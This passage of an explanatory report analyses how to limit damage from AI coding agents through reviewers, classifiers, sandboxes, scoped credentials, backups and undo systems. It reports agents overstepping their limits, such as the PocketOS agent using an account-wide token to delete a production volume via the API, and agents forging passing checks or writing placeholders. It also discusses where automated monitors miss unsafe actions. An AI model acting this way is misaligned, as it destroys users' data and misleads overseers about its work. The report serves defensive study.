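| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

At the third of these rates, 49 out of 50 blocks would be false alarms. If every block went to a person, that person would soon learn to override them. Anthropic's design avoids this by returning the block to the agent, which can usually resolve a false alarm with one more attempt, without involving a person.

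This calculation also helps explain why there are two stages. The fast filter alone misses 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. Among the million actions, it would stop about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 85,000 harmless ones. The second stage removes 95% of these false alarms but lets about ten more dangerous actions through.

False alarms also accumulate when a reviewer applies many rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models on invented tool calls. The study was done for Agent Approve, a company building such a reviewer. With a one-sentence definition for each rule, the eight best models detected 85% to 90% of hazards and raised false alarms in only 1.2% to 2.7% of cases where a rule didn't apply. But each action had to pass 23 rules, so the models interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

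More detailed rules reduced both missed hazards and unnecessary interruptions. When Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 98.2% of hazards instead of 89.3%, and it interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions instead of 30.6%. Three strong models kept most of the improvement when prose replaced the lists of examples, which suggests that the improvement came from stating where each rule's boundary lies. The data were synthetic and included harmless actions made to look dangerous, so these rates shouldn't be assumed to hold in real work. A company can still use the method when writing its own rules. For example, "Block permanent deletion" leaves the model to guess whether the rule covers a dry run or a move to the recycle bin, and the company could add a sentence on each.

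### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The best catch rates above come from dangers that were fairly easy to recognise. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 less clear requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In each case the user was entitled to change only some of the objects, and the others looked much like them. For example, a job belonging to the user's ticket might appear beside a colleague's job with a similar number.

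The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected an object that the user had not authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Some of the 115 were not checked because auto mode treats certain actions as routine. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it evaluated and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no reviewer.

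Ji, Li and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised objects side by side. A language model also did the labelling, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Since the test in April 2026, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as the state of a git repository before a command that could discard work in it.

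The result is consistent with Anthropic's account of its reviewer's errors. A user who says "Cancel my stale jobs" has consented to cancelling some jobs, but the reviewer is a classifier that doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it has no list showing who owns each job. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the output protects against planted instructions.

A single reviewer can therefore have a *c* of 89% on obvious dangers and 19% on ambiguous ones. If a company's dangerous actions were split evenly between the two, its *c* would be 54%. UnderSpecBench showed that agents overstep far more often when the request leaves the target vague, so ambiguous dangers may make up more than half of the total in ordinary work. The reviewer would then be weakest where the agent is most likely to go wrong. Naming the exact target helps the agent and also lets the reviewer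 check the command against it.

### Judging a command by its effects

Some dangerous commands look harmless even to a careful expert. Developers routinely type `make clean` to remove the temporary files left over from building a program, but what the command deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile, so a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell what it will delete. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of one project where `make clean` removes the temporary files and another where it removes the source code and its history.

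Their system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, recording which files change and which connections the command attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, about 99% smaller than the original.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
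5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Of 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35% to 94% with six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1% of these. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems. About 40% of those tasks contained planted instructions, so this second result doesn't measure accidents alone. Wu and colleagues ran each system only once per task.

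A report of this kind might have saved the developer who lost 48,000 files, because a trial run on a faithful copy of the folders would have listed tens of thousands of deletions in the live project. It would have helped PocketOS less, because restoring a snapshot of a container can't undo a request to a cloud provider. Caper therefore cuts the network and reports only that the command tried to connect, so the reviewer would have had to judge the deletion of the Railway volume from the request alone.

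### What a catch rate is worth

A reviewer who catches a fraction *c* of failures raises the break-even failure rate from *b* / *L* to *b* / (*L*(1 − *c*)). Without a reviewer, the break-even rate for a task worth $50 and an accident costing $500,000 is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how much each measured catch rate would raise this rate, and how often the company with 500 tasks a day would have an accident if its agents' failure rate before review, *q*, were 1 in 10,000.

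| Reviewer | Catch rate *c* | Break-even *q*, per 10,000 tasks | Working days between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 20 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 | 21 |
| Testers, whole study | 13.6% | 1.16 | 23 |
| Automated, ambiguous requests | 19% | 1.23 | 25 |
| People with plain-language prompts | 59.6% | 2.5 | 50 |
| Automated, 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 5.9 | 118 |
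| Automated, clearly dangerous commands | 89% | 9.1 | 182 |

The company can tolerate an agent that is 16% worse if a person reviews its actions as well as the average tester, or nine times worse with the automated reviewer at its best. Neither reviewer is close to good enough for the founder with a single business, who would need a catch rate of 99.92% to get from a *q* of 1 in 10,000 to the limit of about 1 in 12.5 million.

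The table leaves out the cost of people's time, and each dollar spent on answering prompts reduces the benefit *b*. With a catch rate of 13.6%, once review costs more than $6.80 per $50 task, the loss of benefit outweighs the accidents avoided. At $100 an hour, $6.80 buys about four minutes of review. The people in Yan's first group took about eight seconds per prompt, so they could answer some 30 prompts in that time. If a task produces more prompts than that and the person answering them catches as little as the testers did, the company would do better on average with no confirmation.

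### Which confirmations deserve attention

Approval fatigue is a reason to ask less often, which gives people time to think, but they also need enough information to reach the right answer. A company could let an agent edit and test code without interruption and ask only before it deletes something in production. Even at the start of a session, though, the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and Yan's second group judged prompts no better than the first despite having fewer of them.

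A confirmation prompt should name the exact target and the effect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent prepare everything, state what it is about to do and what will change, and then request approval for that specific action, rather than ask a generic "are you sure". A person needs to know the script to judge "run cleanup.py?", but can judge "delete 55,550 files, of which 48,218 are in the live project" without knowing what a directory junction is. The harness should take these numbers from the file system or a trial run, because an agent that is wrong about what a command will affect will also describe it wrongly.

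Whole plans are worth reviewing because they show how the agent has understood the task. A user who asked for a cleanup of old branches can see from the plan that the agent intends to delete them on the shared server. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do consider plans before approving them. But a plan can't cover what the agent decides later. No sensible plan for the PocketOS agent's task would have mentioned deleting a volume. Approving a plan should therefore authorise only the destructive actions listed in it, and the harness should ask again about any others.

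The remaining kind of confirmation starts with the agent, when it stops because it lacks something it needs, a habit that may help explain OpenHands' low rate of overstepping. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe three situations that justify a pause:

- Information is missing. The user wrote "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah or how much, and the agent should ask for exactly those details.
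- The agent can't confirm the state of the system, for example whether the previous command worked. It should make one limited check and hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the question.
- The next step has a large effect that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The agent should describe the step and wait.

Researchers tested seven models on 120 simulated scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had already supplied everything needed to proceed. Without instructions to be careful, the models paused in 51% to 80% of the scenarios that called for it. Adding written instructions raised this share for every model but made some of them almost useless. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without the instructions but only one with them, because it kept asking for permission the user had already given.

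The researchers then moved the decision out of the agent's prompt and into the harness. Before each tool call, a program checked that every required detail was present and that the state of the system was known, and a separate model judged whether the user had authorised the action. All seven models now held back in 88% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 18 to 22 of the 24 authorised tasks. The completion range is rough because there were only 24 tasks, and the scenarios covered only personnel records and server maintenance.

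Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also argue that the company should decide which actions are high-impact and tie that decision to particular tools, rather than let the model judge from the request. In UnderSpecBench, the fact that a system was in production hardly ever made the agents hesitate, so the harness has to impose a pause before a production deletion.

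## How far do sandboxes, permissions and backups limit the damage?

A pause before a production deletion only helps if the reviewer gives the right answer. If the agent's credentials don't work in production, its command fails there even when the agent, the automated reviewer and the user have all misjudged it. Access limits, backups and undo features reduce the damage without requiring the agent to have better judgement. Access limits lower the destructive failure rate, *q*, because fewer mistakes reach anything valuable, while backups and undo features lower the loss, *L*, from the mistakes that remain.

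### Keeping valuable things out of reach

A sandbox usually has a list of what a command may touch, and the operating system refuses everything else. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical list for a research system. A command can read the system folders it needs and write only to a temporary copy of the project. It has no network access unless the tool has declared a need for it, and then a local proxy forwards its requests only to approved addresses. An `rm` command aimed at the wrong folder either fails or deletes part of the copy. A sandbox protects only what its configuration covers, so a shared folder left writable is as exposed as before.

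The copy must also be separate from the original. The developer who lost 48,000 files had a test copy, but it contained junctions that led to his live project. A copied database application is just as dangerous if its settings still contain the address and password of the production database.

Credentials can limit which environments an agent can reach and which operations it can perform. An agent fixing a login problem in staging needs a token that works in staging, and it rarely needs permission to delete storage. Either restriction would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and even a single environment within it. The PocketOS agent found a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab describes these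 tokens as limiting where the holder can act. To limit what the holder can do there, he points to OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside application specific permissions.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing credentials separately for each task. Its program keeps the user's keys in a local vault and releases only those the request seems to need, so a request to send a Slack message releases the Slack key but not the bank's. By default, the program looks for the service's name in the request, so "tell Anna I'm running late" would release no keys. The paper describes automatically finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions as an open problem.

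Suppose one in ten of a company's tasks needs production access, and the company issues production tokens only for those tasks. If dangerous mistakes are equally likely on every task, a *q* of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 100,000. The gain is smaller if most dangerous mistakes happen on the tasks that need production access.

### Looking before the change takes effect

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Patil and colleagues note that infrastructure products such as AWS and Kubernetes already support dry runs, and suggest that other services show users the result of an agent's action before it becomes final. Railway has a similar feature called staged changes. When someone uses it to add a service or remove a database, they can review a list of differences, and nothing happens until they press "deploy". The PocketOS agent bypassed this feature by calling the API directly.

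The result of a dry run can go out of date before the real command runs. Suppose the dry run shows that "delete the oldest backup" would remove backup 14. If a scheduled job then removes backup 14, the real command will delete backup 15. The harness can prevent this by running the real command only on the items listed in the dry run.

GoEX can also test an undo before anyone needs it. It copies a folder into a container, runs the action and then the proposed undo, and compares the files with the originals. Copying a large database would be impractical, so a language model creates a small imitation of it. The imitation may lack a linked table or automatic rule that would make the undo fail on the real database.

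### What a restore is worth

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or program doing the recovery already has the authority to write that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A snapshot can meet the first condition if the agent cannot delete it, overwrite it or shorten its retention period. A company can arrange this by giving the backup program its own account and keeping that account's credentials off any machine where the agent runs. Delayed deletion also meets the condition, because the system keeps data marked as deleted for a fixed period, during which anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion.

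For the $50 task with a possible loss of $500,000, the break-even *q* was 1 in 10,000. Suppose a tested restore reduces the loss to $5,000, made up of the engineers' time and the few orders placed since the last backup. The break-even *q* is then 50 / 5,000, or 1 in 100, without any change to the agent.

This calculation assumes that the restore always works. If it fails, the company still loses the full $500,000, and even a small chance of failure has a large effect on the average:

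| Chance that the restore works | Average loss | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | $54,500 | 1 in 1,090 |
| 99% | $9,950 | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | $5,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a backup has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the company can tolerate less than a tenth as many accidents as it could with a perfect backup. The company therefore has to test that it can restore its data. GitLab's engineers didn't discover that their regular backups had been failing until they needed one. Backup frequency matters too. An accident at a random time loses, on average, the changes made over half the interval between backups, or 12 hours of changes if backups are daily.

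Few companies would want to operate at the new break-even rate, a *q* of 1 in 100. With 500 tasks a day, the company would have to restore its database five times a day, and accidents would use up all of the benefit. If *q* stays at 1 in 10,000, it would restore the database about once every 20 working days, and accidents would use up 1% of the benefit.

The founder whose business could not survive a permanent loss still has a stricter limit. At a *q* of 1 in 10,000, a year of 125,000 tasks would produce about 12 accidents. To keep the chance of ruin in that year to 1%, restores must fail no more than about once in 1,250 attempts. The founder could not confirm a failure rate that low with a few practice restores, so adding a second, separate copy would probably be more useful than testing the first one further.

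### What Railway changed

Before the PocketOS accident, a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes that API deletions now have the same 48-hour window and that Railway also delays deleting backups.

He also says in his post that Railway recovered the PocketOS database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's API call triggered a chain of deletions that made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, while Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover several months of data. The reports probably differ because early ones described a recovery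 still in progress. Railway has an interest in presenting the outcome favourably, but if its account is right, PocketOS suffered a serious outage and did not permanently lose its database.

The changes fix the fault that this agent ran into, and the 48-hour window should save many customers who notice a deletion quickly. But if an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening, the window closes at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The window also doesn't help if an agent with the database's own password deletes every table but leaves the volume in place.

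Railway has done less about the token. Abdelwahab blames a process whose easiest option gave the token more access than the job required, and says Railway will review how it presents the options. Until customers choose narrower tokens, an agent that finds an account-wide token can still reach production.

### Undo systems built for agents

GoEX is an early example of a system designed to let people undo an agent's actions. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. They would therefore let the agent act first, provided that the user can undo the action or that its possible harm has a limit. For databases, GoEX offers two methods:

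- In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation for each action. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the reverse operation may be wrong.
- In the second, the database holds the changes in an open transaction until the user either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back. This gives a guaranteed undo at a higher performance cost, and other users may have to wait.

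The paper describes a design and reports no recovery rates. Later researchers have measured them, though mostly in small tests of their own systems.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that copies the agent's folder before any command that might change it and restores the copy if the command ends with an error. It restored the folder in all 20 test failures. The paper reports a time overhead of 14.5%, but in its own figures, installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the copy and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. A more serious limitation is that the prototype restores the folder only after an error. A command that deletes the wrong files usually finishes without one, so the prototype would discard the only copy of those files.

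Cordon checks the result of the whole task before making it permanent:

1. The agent changes files in a shadow copy, which it can read back as if the changes were real.
2. Messages, API calls and other outward actions wait in a queue.
3. When the task is finished, a program checks all the changes and queued actions together against the company's rules.
4. If they pass, Cordon copies the changes to the real project and releases the queue. If not, it discards both.

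The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action. An unprotected agent completed all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Only nine of the workflows involved mass deletion, and most of the others involved leaked secrets or changes to sensitive files. Cordon stopped the mass deletions because the number of files exceeded a set threshold, a rule that would not catch the deletion of one wrong branch. The researchers wrote both the system and the test, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop mistakes they did not anticipate.

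Their rollback test is more informative because it includes Git, which many developers rely on to undo an agent's changes. In each of 15 trials, a scripted agent took a bad step, the system undid it, and a check established whether work could continue:

| Method | Median rollback time | Differences left behind (median) | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
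| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and reset left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Adding a clean command removed them, but Git still failed to restore some file permissions. Cordon rolls back quickly because it does most of the work in advance. Over the 45 workflows, average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a user approved the risky actions, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the user rejected them, because rejection ended the task early. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

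*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go ahead immediately because the agent can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. Atomix sends the email only after every other step has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings.

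The researchers gave an agent 30 retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, compared with 0% to 7% for most other methods. A method that restarts from saved checkpoints did about as well, at 53%, but it was worse at holding back emails. In 500 trials where the agent had prepared an email that should not go out, Atomix sent none, the checkpoint method sent 200, and a method that reverses actions afterwards sent 400. Two other methods also sent none, but each needed more custom code for the email tool.

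These tests measure recovery from technical faults, such as a tool that times out. Atomix doesn't check whether an action is what the user wanted, although a company can add its own check before the final step. Without one, Atomix will delete the wrong storage volume if the agent chooses it and every tool works.

### Why an undo can still fail

Recovery features have a poor public record. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people using one in real work with an agent. The feature fully recovered the run in 19 cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, with 10 unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in only one of 15 reports. These counts can't be read as failure rates, because most of the reports are complaints filed on GitHub, and people rarely file one when an undo works. Language models did the initial sorting, although Hapuarachchi checked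 the final labels.

Undo functions have failed in individual reported cases. One user of the coding agent Aider typed `/undo` to reverse a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started.

Restoring an old state can also destroy good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that an agent edited and another writer then changed. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot brought back the original text but erased the other writer's changes. Merging the versions preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the program left the decision to a person. The same problem affects databases: if an agent creates a table by mistake and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table to restore the original state also deletes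 the colleague's row.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tested ways to undo one change to an agent's own settings and other stored state while keeping a later change. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded 300 times out of 300 when the later change was elsewhere, but only 159 times when both affected the same part. A company faces the same choice when an agent deletes one table from its database. It can usually save more data by restoring the backup to a separate server and copying back the missing table than by restoring the whole database.

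The agent's transcript also has to match the restored system. Otherwise, it still describes a deletion that has been undone, and the agent may act on it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the environment and the transcript to the same point and adds a record of the abandoned attempt, so the agent has a reason not to repeat it.

### Effects that nobody can take back

Backups can't unsend an email or undo the leak of a customer list. Engineers use the term "compensating action" for a second action that makes up for the first. For example, a company can refund a payment, but the customer may already have missed the rent. Hapuarachchi found no agent product that offered compensating actions for an agent's effects on outside systems. The products instead try to prevent such effects with approvals and sandboxes.

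Many tools that agents use can have irreversible effects. In Waghmare and Sufi's list of 536 tools, 333 are labelled read-only. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (57%) are labelled irreversible, including tools that send content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse. The share therefore depends heavily on what counts as irreversible.

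Recovering from a fault can repeat an action that affects outside systems, just as a harness that restarts after a crash can run a command twice. If a bank makes a payment but its confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether to try again. In *UndoBench* (2026), simply retrying after a fault duplicated an effect in 512 of 960 trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on the request that lets the server detect and ignore repeats. The duplicates disappeared on the three test services that supported these keys, but a key has no effect on a service that ignores it.

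Agents make this harder because, after a restore, they may word a repeated request differently. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that the service can then treat it as a new request and pay twice. The harness should therefore record outside actions where a restore can't overwrite them, and check that record before allowing an action to be repeated. For a payment or a message, the only reliable protection is a check before it is sent.

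### What the limits cost

Sandboxes are least useful when the job is to change the real system. Patil and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to change the state of their operating system. The agent can test the change in a container, but the change must eventually be made outside it. A company can also test a database migration on a copy, but the migration has no value until it runs in production. The agent can still do most of the work without production access if it writes and tests a script that a separate program runs after a check.

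Someone also has to configure the limits and keep them correct. Atomix needs about 17 lines of code per tool to describe what the tool affects and whether the effect is reversible. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Labels from toolmakers are only a partial solution. The MCP standard lets a tool declare that it is read-only or destructive, but has no label for how to reverse an action or how long reversal remains possible. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the standard labels into their own categories, the result differed from their draft list for 118 of 481 tools.

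Limits that are too tight also cause trouble, so narrow tokens need to be as easy to get as broad ones. An engineer who has to request a new token three times a day will be tempted to create one that works everywhere and leave it on the laptop, where the next agent can find it.

### When safeguards multiply

Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail once in 10,000 times only if their failures are independent. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *when the first has already failed*. If backups disappear with the volume they protect, they fail whenever the first safeguard does, so the pair fails once in 100 times, as often as the first safeguard alone. PocketOS's ordinary backups were of this kind. A copy stored elsewhere, such as the offsite ones Railway keeps for disasters, can survive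 the deletion of the volume and the backups on it.

A small overlap in failures is enough to invalidate the calculation, as with a vote among machines. If the two safeguards share a tenth of their failures, the pair fails about once in 925 times.

The same applies to a longer chain. Suppose the company's agents have a *q* of 1 in 10,000, and three safeguards stand between a dangerous action and a permanent loss:

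- The automated reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions.
- Nobody notices the deletion within the 48-hour window in 5% of cases.
- The restore from an offsite backup fails 1% of the time.

The first figure comes from Anthropic's test, and the other two are invented. If all the failures are independent, the company permanently loses data on about one task in 118 million, or once in 940 years at 125,000 tasks a year. The expected time between permanent losses falls to about 45 years if, in one of every 100 accidents that get past the reviewer, the agent uses a token that can also cancel the delay and delete the offsite backup. That token then accounts for 95% of the remaining risk, so removing its permission to delete backups would help far more than testing the backup more often, which would barely reduce the risk.

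Several safeguards can also fail together when damage goes unnoticed. If an agent overwrites old customer records and nobody opens them for two months, the 48-hour window will have passed. A company that keeps backups for only 30 days will also have replaced every good copy with a damaged one. Keeping one backup a month for a year would protect against this, but adding more daily backups with the same 30-day limit would not.

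Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they depend on different things. An automated reviewer and a person reading the same prompt can both misunderstand "clean up old branches". A token that can't delete branches on the shared server blocks the command however anyone reads the request, and a backup in another account remains if the token turns out to have more permissions than intended. The company can check proposed safeguards by listing everything that each credential within the agent's reach could delete. If one credential could delete both the data and its last backup, the two count as a single copy.

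## Which applications tolerate a high failure rate?

An agent that fails nine times in ten can still be worth running, even with permission to delete every file it can reach, if those files are disposable copies. Four conditions make a high failure rate tolerable:

- **A failed attempt costs little.** At a 10% success rate, an agent fails nine times on average for each success. Nine failures cost $18 if each uses $2 of computing, and $9,000 if each takes $1,000 of an engineer's time to clean up.
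- **A wrong result is cheap to detect.**
- **Nothing outside the workspace changes.** If each attempt has a destructive failure rate *q* of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 22 attempts has about a 1 in 455 chance of destroying something.
- **Another attempt has a fresh chance of success.** An agent that misreads the request the same way every time gains nothing from a retry.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

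If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give a 99% chance.

Someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, that share falls to 0.9%. The same checker does much worse on harder tasks:

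| Chance that an attempt is right | Wrong share of accepted answers, if the checker accepts 5% of wrong ones | The same, if it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 50% |

More attempts don't lower these shares. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, right or wrong, then the chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts is (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ). As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of a right answer approaches *a* / *s*. With the 5% checker and a 10% success rate, 22 attempts end in a right answer 67% of the time, a wrong answer 30% of the time and no accepted answer 3% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise the chance of a right answer only to 69%.

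Whether a checker is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With the 5% checker, the accepted answers are worth using only if the harm from a wrong one is less than 2.2 times the benefit of a right one. With the 0.1% checker, that limit rises to 111 times the benefit.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how many attempts a model should make at short programming problems when wrong answers are penalised. They accepted the first program that passed the usual tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. An accepted program earned one point if it was right and lost between zero and eight if it was wrong. When wrong programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where wrong programs are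 more likely to pass the usual tests. For some weak models, the best number of attempts was zero when the penalty was more than one point.

### When another attempt is no better than the last

The formula for repeated attempts also overstates the benefit of retries when the agent almost never solves some of the problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems in one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the model's measured success rate on each problem, Iyengar calculates only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, tended to fail on the same ones.

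An agent can therefore solve more problems in total by giving up on some. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that if each attempt at a problem has probability *p* of success, planning one more attempt after *k* others adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ to the expected number of problems solved. A tenth attempt is most valuable on a problem with a 1 in 10 chance of success per attempt. It adds almost nothing when the chance is 1 in 1,000, or when it is 9 in 10, because an earlier attempt has probably succeeded. Many published methods nevertheless give the hardest problems the most attempts. On hard sets of problems, the best of these methods achieved at most 13% of the improvement possible with an ideal allocation.

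An ideal allocation requires a good checker and knowledge of which problems are solvable, for example from a related model's earlier runs. The benefit Bae measured remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

### Mathematics that a program can check

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, almost fully meets the first three conditions. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

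A 97% failure rate was tolerable here because about $20,000 of computing still produced two results, each of a kind that would merit a paper in a good journal. The same rate would rule out almost any other product.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that gives an agent full shell access in its container, so the agent could delete everything there. The container has no network connection, and only the text of the proof leaves it. A checker in a second container confirms that the text proves exactly the stated conjecture and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, then verifies every step from scratch. An agent that wiped its own container would lose one attempt, so *L* is at most $300 and some time.

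The fourth condition holds only for some problems. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various setups, and reports these totals:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| All others | 0 of 172 |

The 172 extra attempts cost about $200,000 and solved three more problems. If all 192 attempts had had the same chance of success, about a dozen of the 172 would have succeeded. A different approach may solve more problems than repetition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

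Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how AI systems solved a problem whose wording on the website was so vague that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another problem whose answer depended on the meaning of "density". An agent disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, while a third remains open. A request to "clean up old branches" can be ambiguous in the same way, but mathematicians can settle the wording once, before any attempt begins. For the benchmark, Bloom personally reviewed the statements that an AI system had translated into Lean.

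### Programs with a score

Some searches are designed to tolerate thousands of failed attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model modifies programs and an evaluator scores the results. The better programs become the starting point for the next round. Each evaluation has a fixed time limit, so a program that never finishes wastes only a known amount of computing.

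*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for arranging circles in a container, at a total cost of $28. The system makes one model call per round and keeps the best program so far. A separate verifier checks the packings using simple geometry.

The model in such a system often needs no access. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) notes that the best-known systems by default generate each program in one request, without tools for running it. The evaluator still has to run unfamiliar code, so it needs a sandbox. It also has to measure the right thing, since an evaluator that overlooked tiny overlaps between circles, for example, would reward programs for producing them.

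### Code on a branch

Software development is by far the largest use of agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified about 177,000 publicly available agent tools and found that software accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that about half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public API are for software engineering, and that fields such as customer service and finance account for a few percent each.

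Much software engineering work can tolerate failure. An agent can write code on its own branch, which leaves the main version unchanged until someone merges the branch. If the code fails its tests, the developer can delete the branch. Tests also help agents recover. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering, but only 19% of the time in computer use.

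Tests are weaker checks than proofs, however. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that tests can pass wrong code and fail correct code. Having a second model choose among several attempts helps somewhat. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in an agent's run and used it to pick the most promising run for each task. This raised success on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on two other benchmarks by 3.1 and 8.4 points.

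The same researchers found agents that forged a passing check or wrote a placeholder instead of a solution, mostly in open-ended tasks without an automatic check. A company should therefore run the final tests on a separate machine, from a copy that the agent can't edit. The tests must not connect to production, or a failed attempt could still delete live data. Merging bad code is usually reversible too, unless the code has already changed a database or reached customers.

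### When only part of the job can be undone

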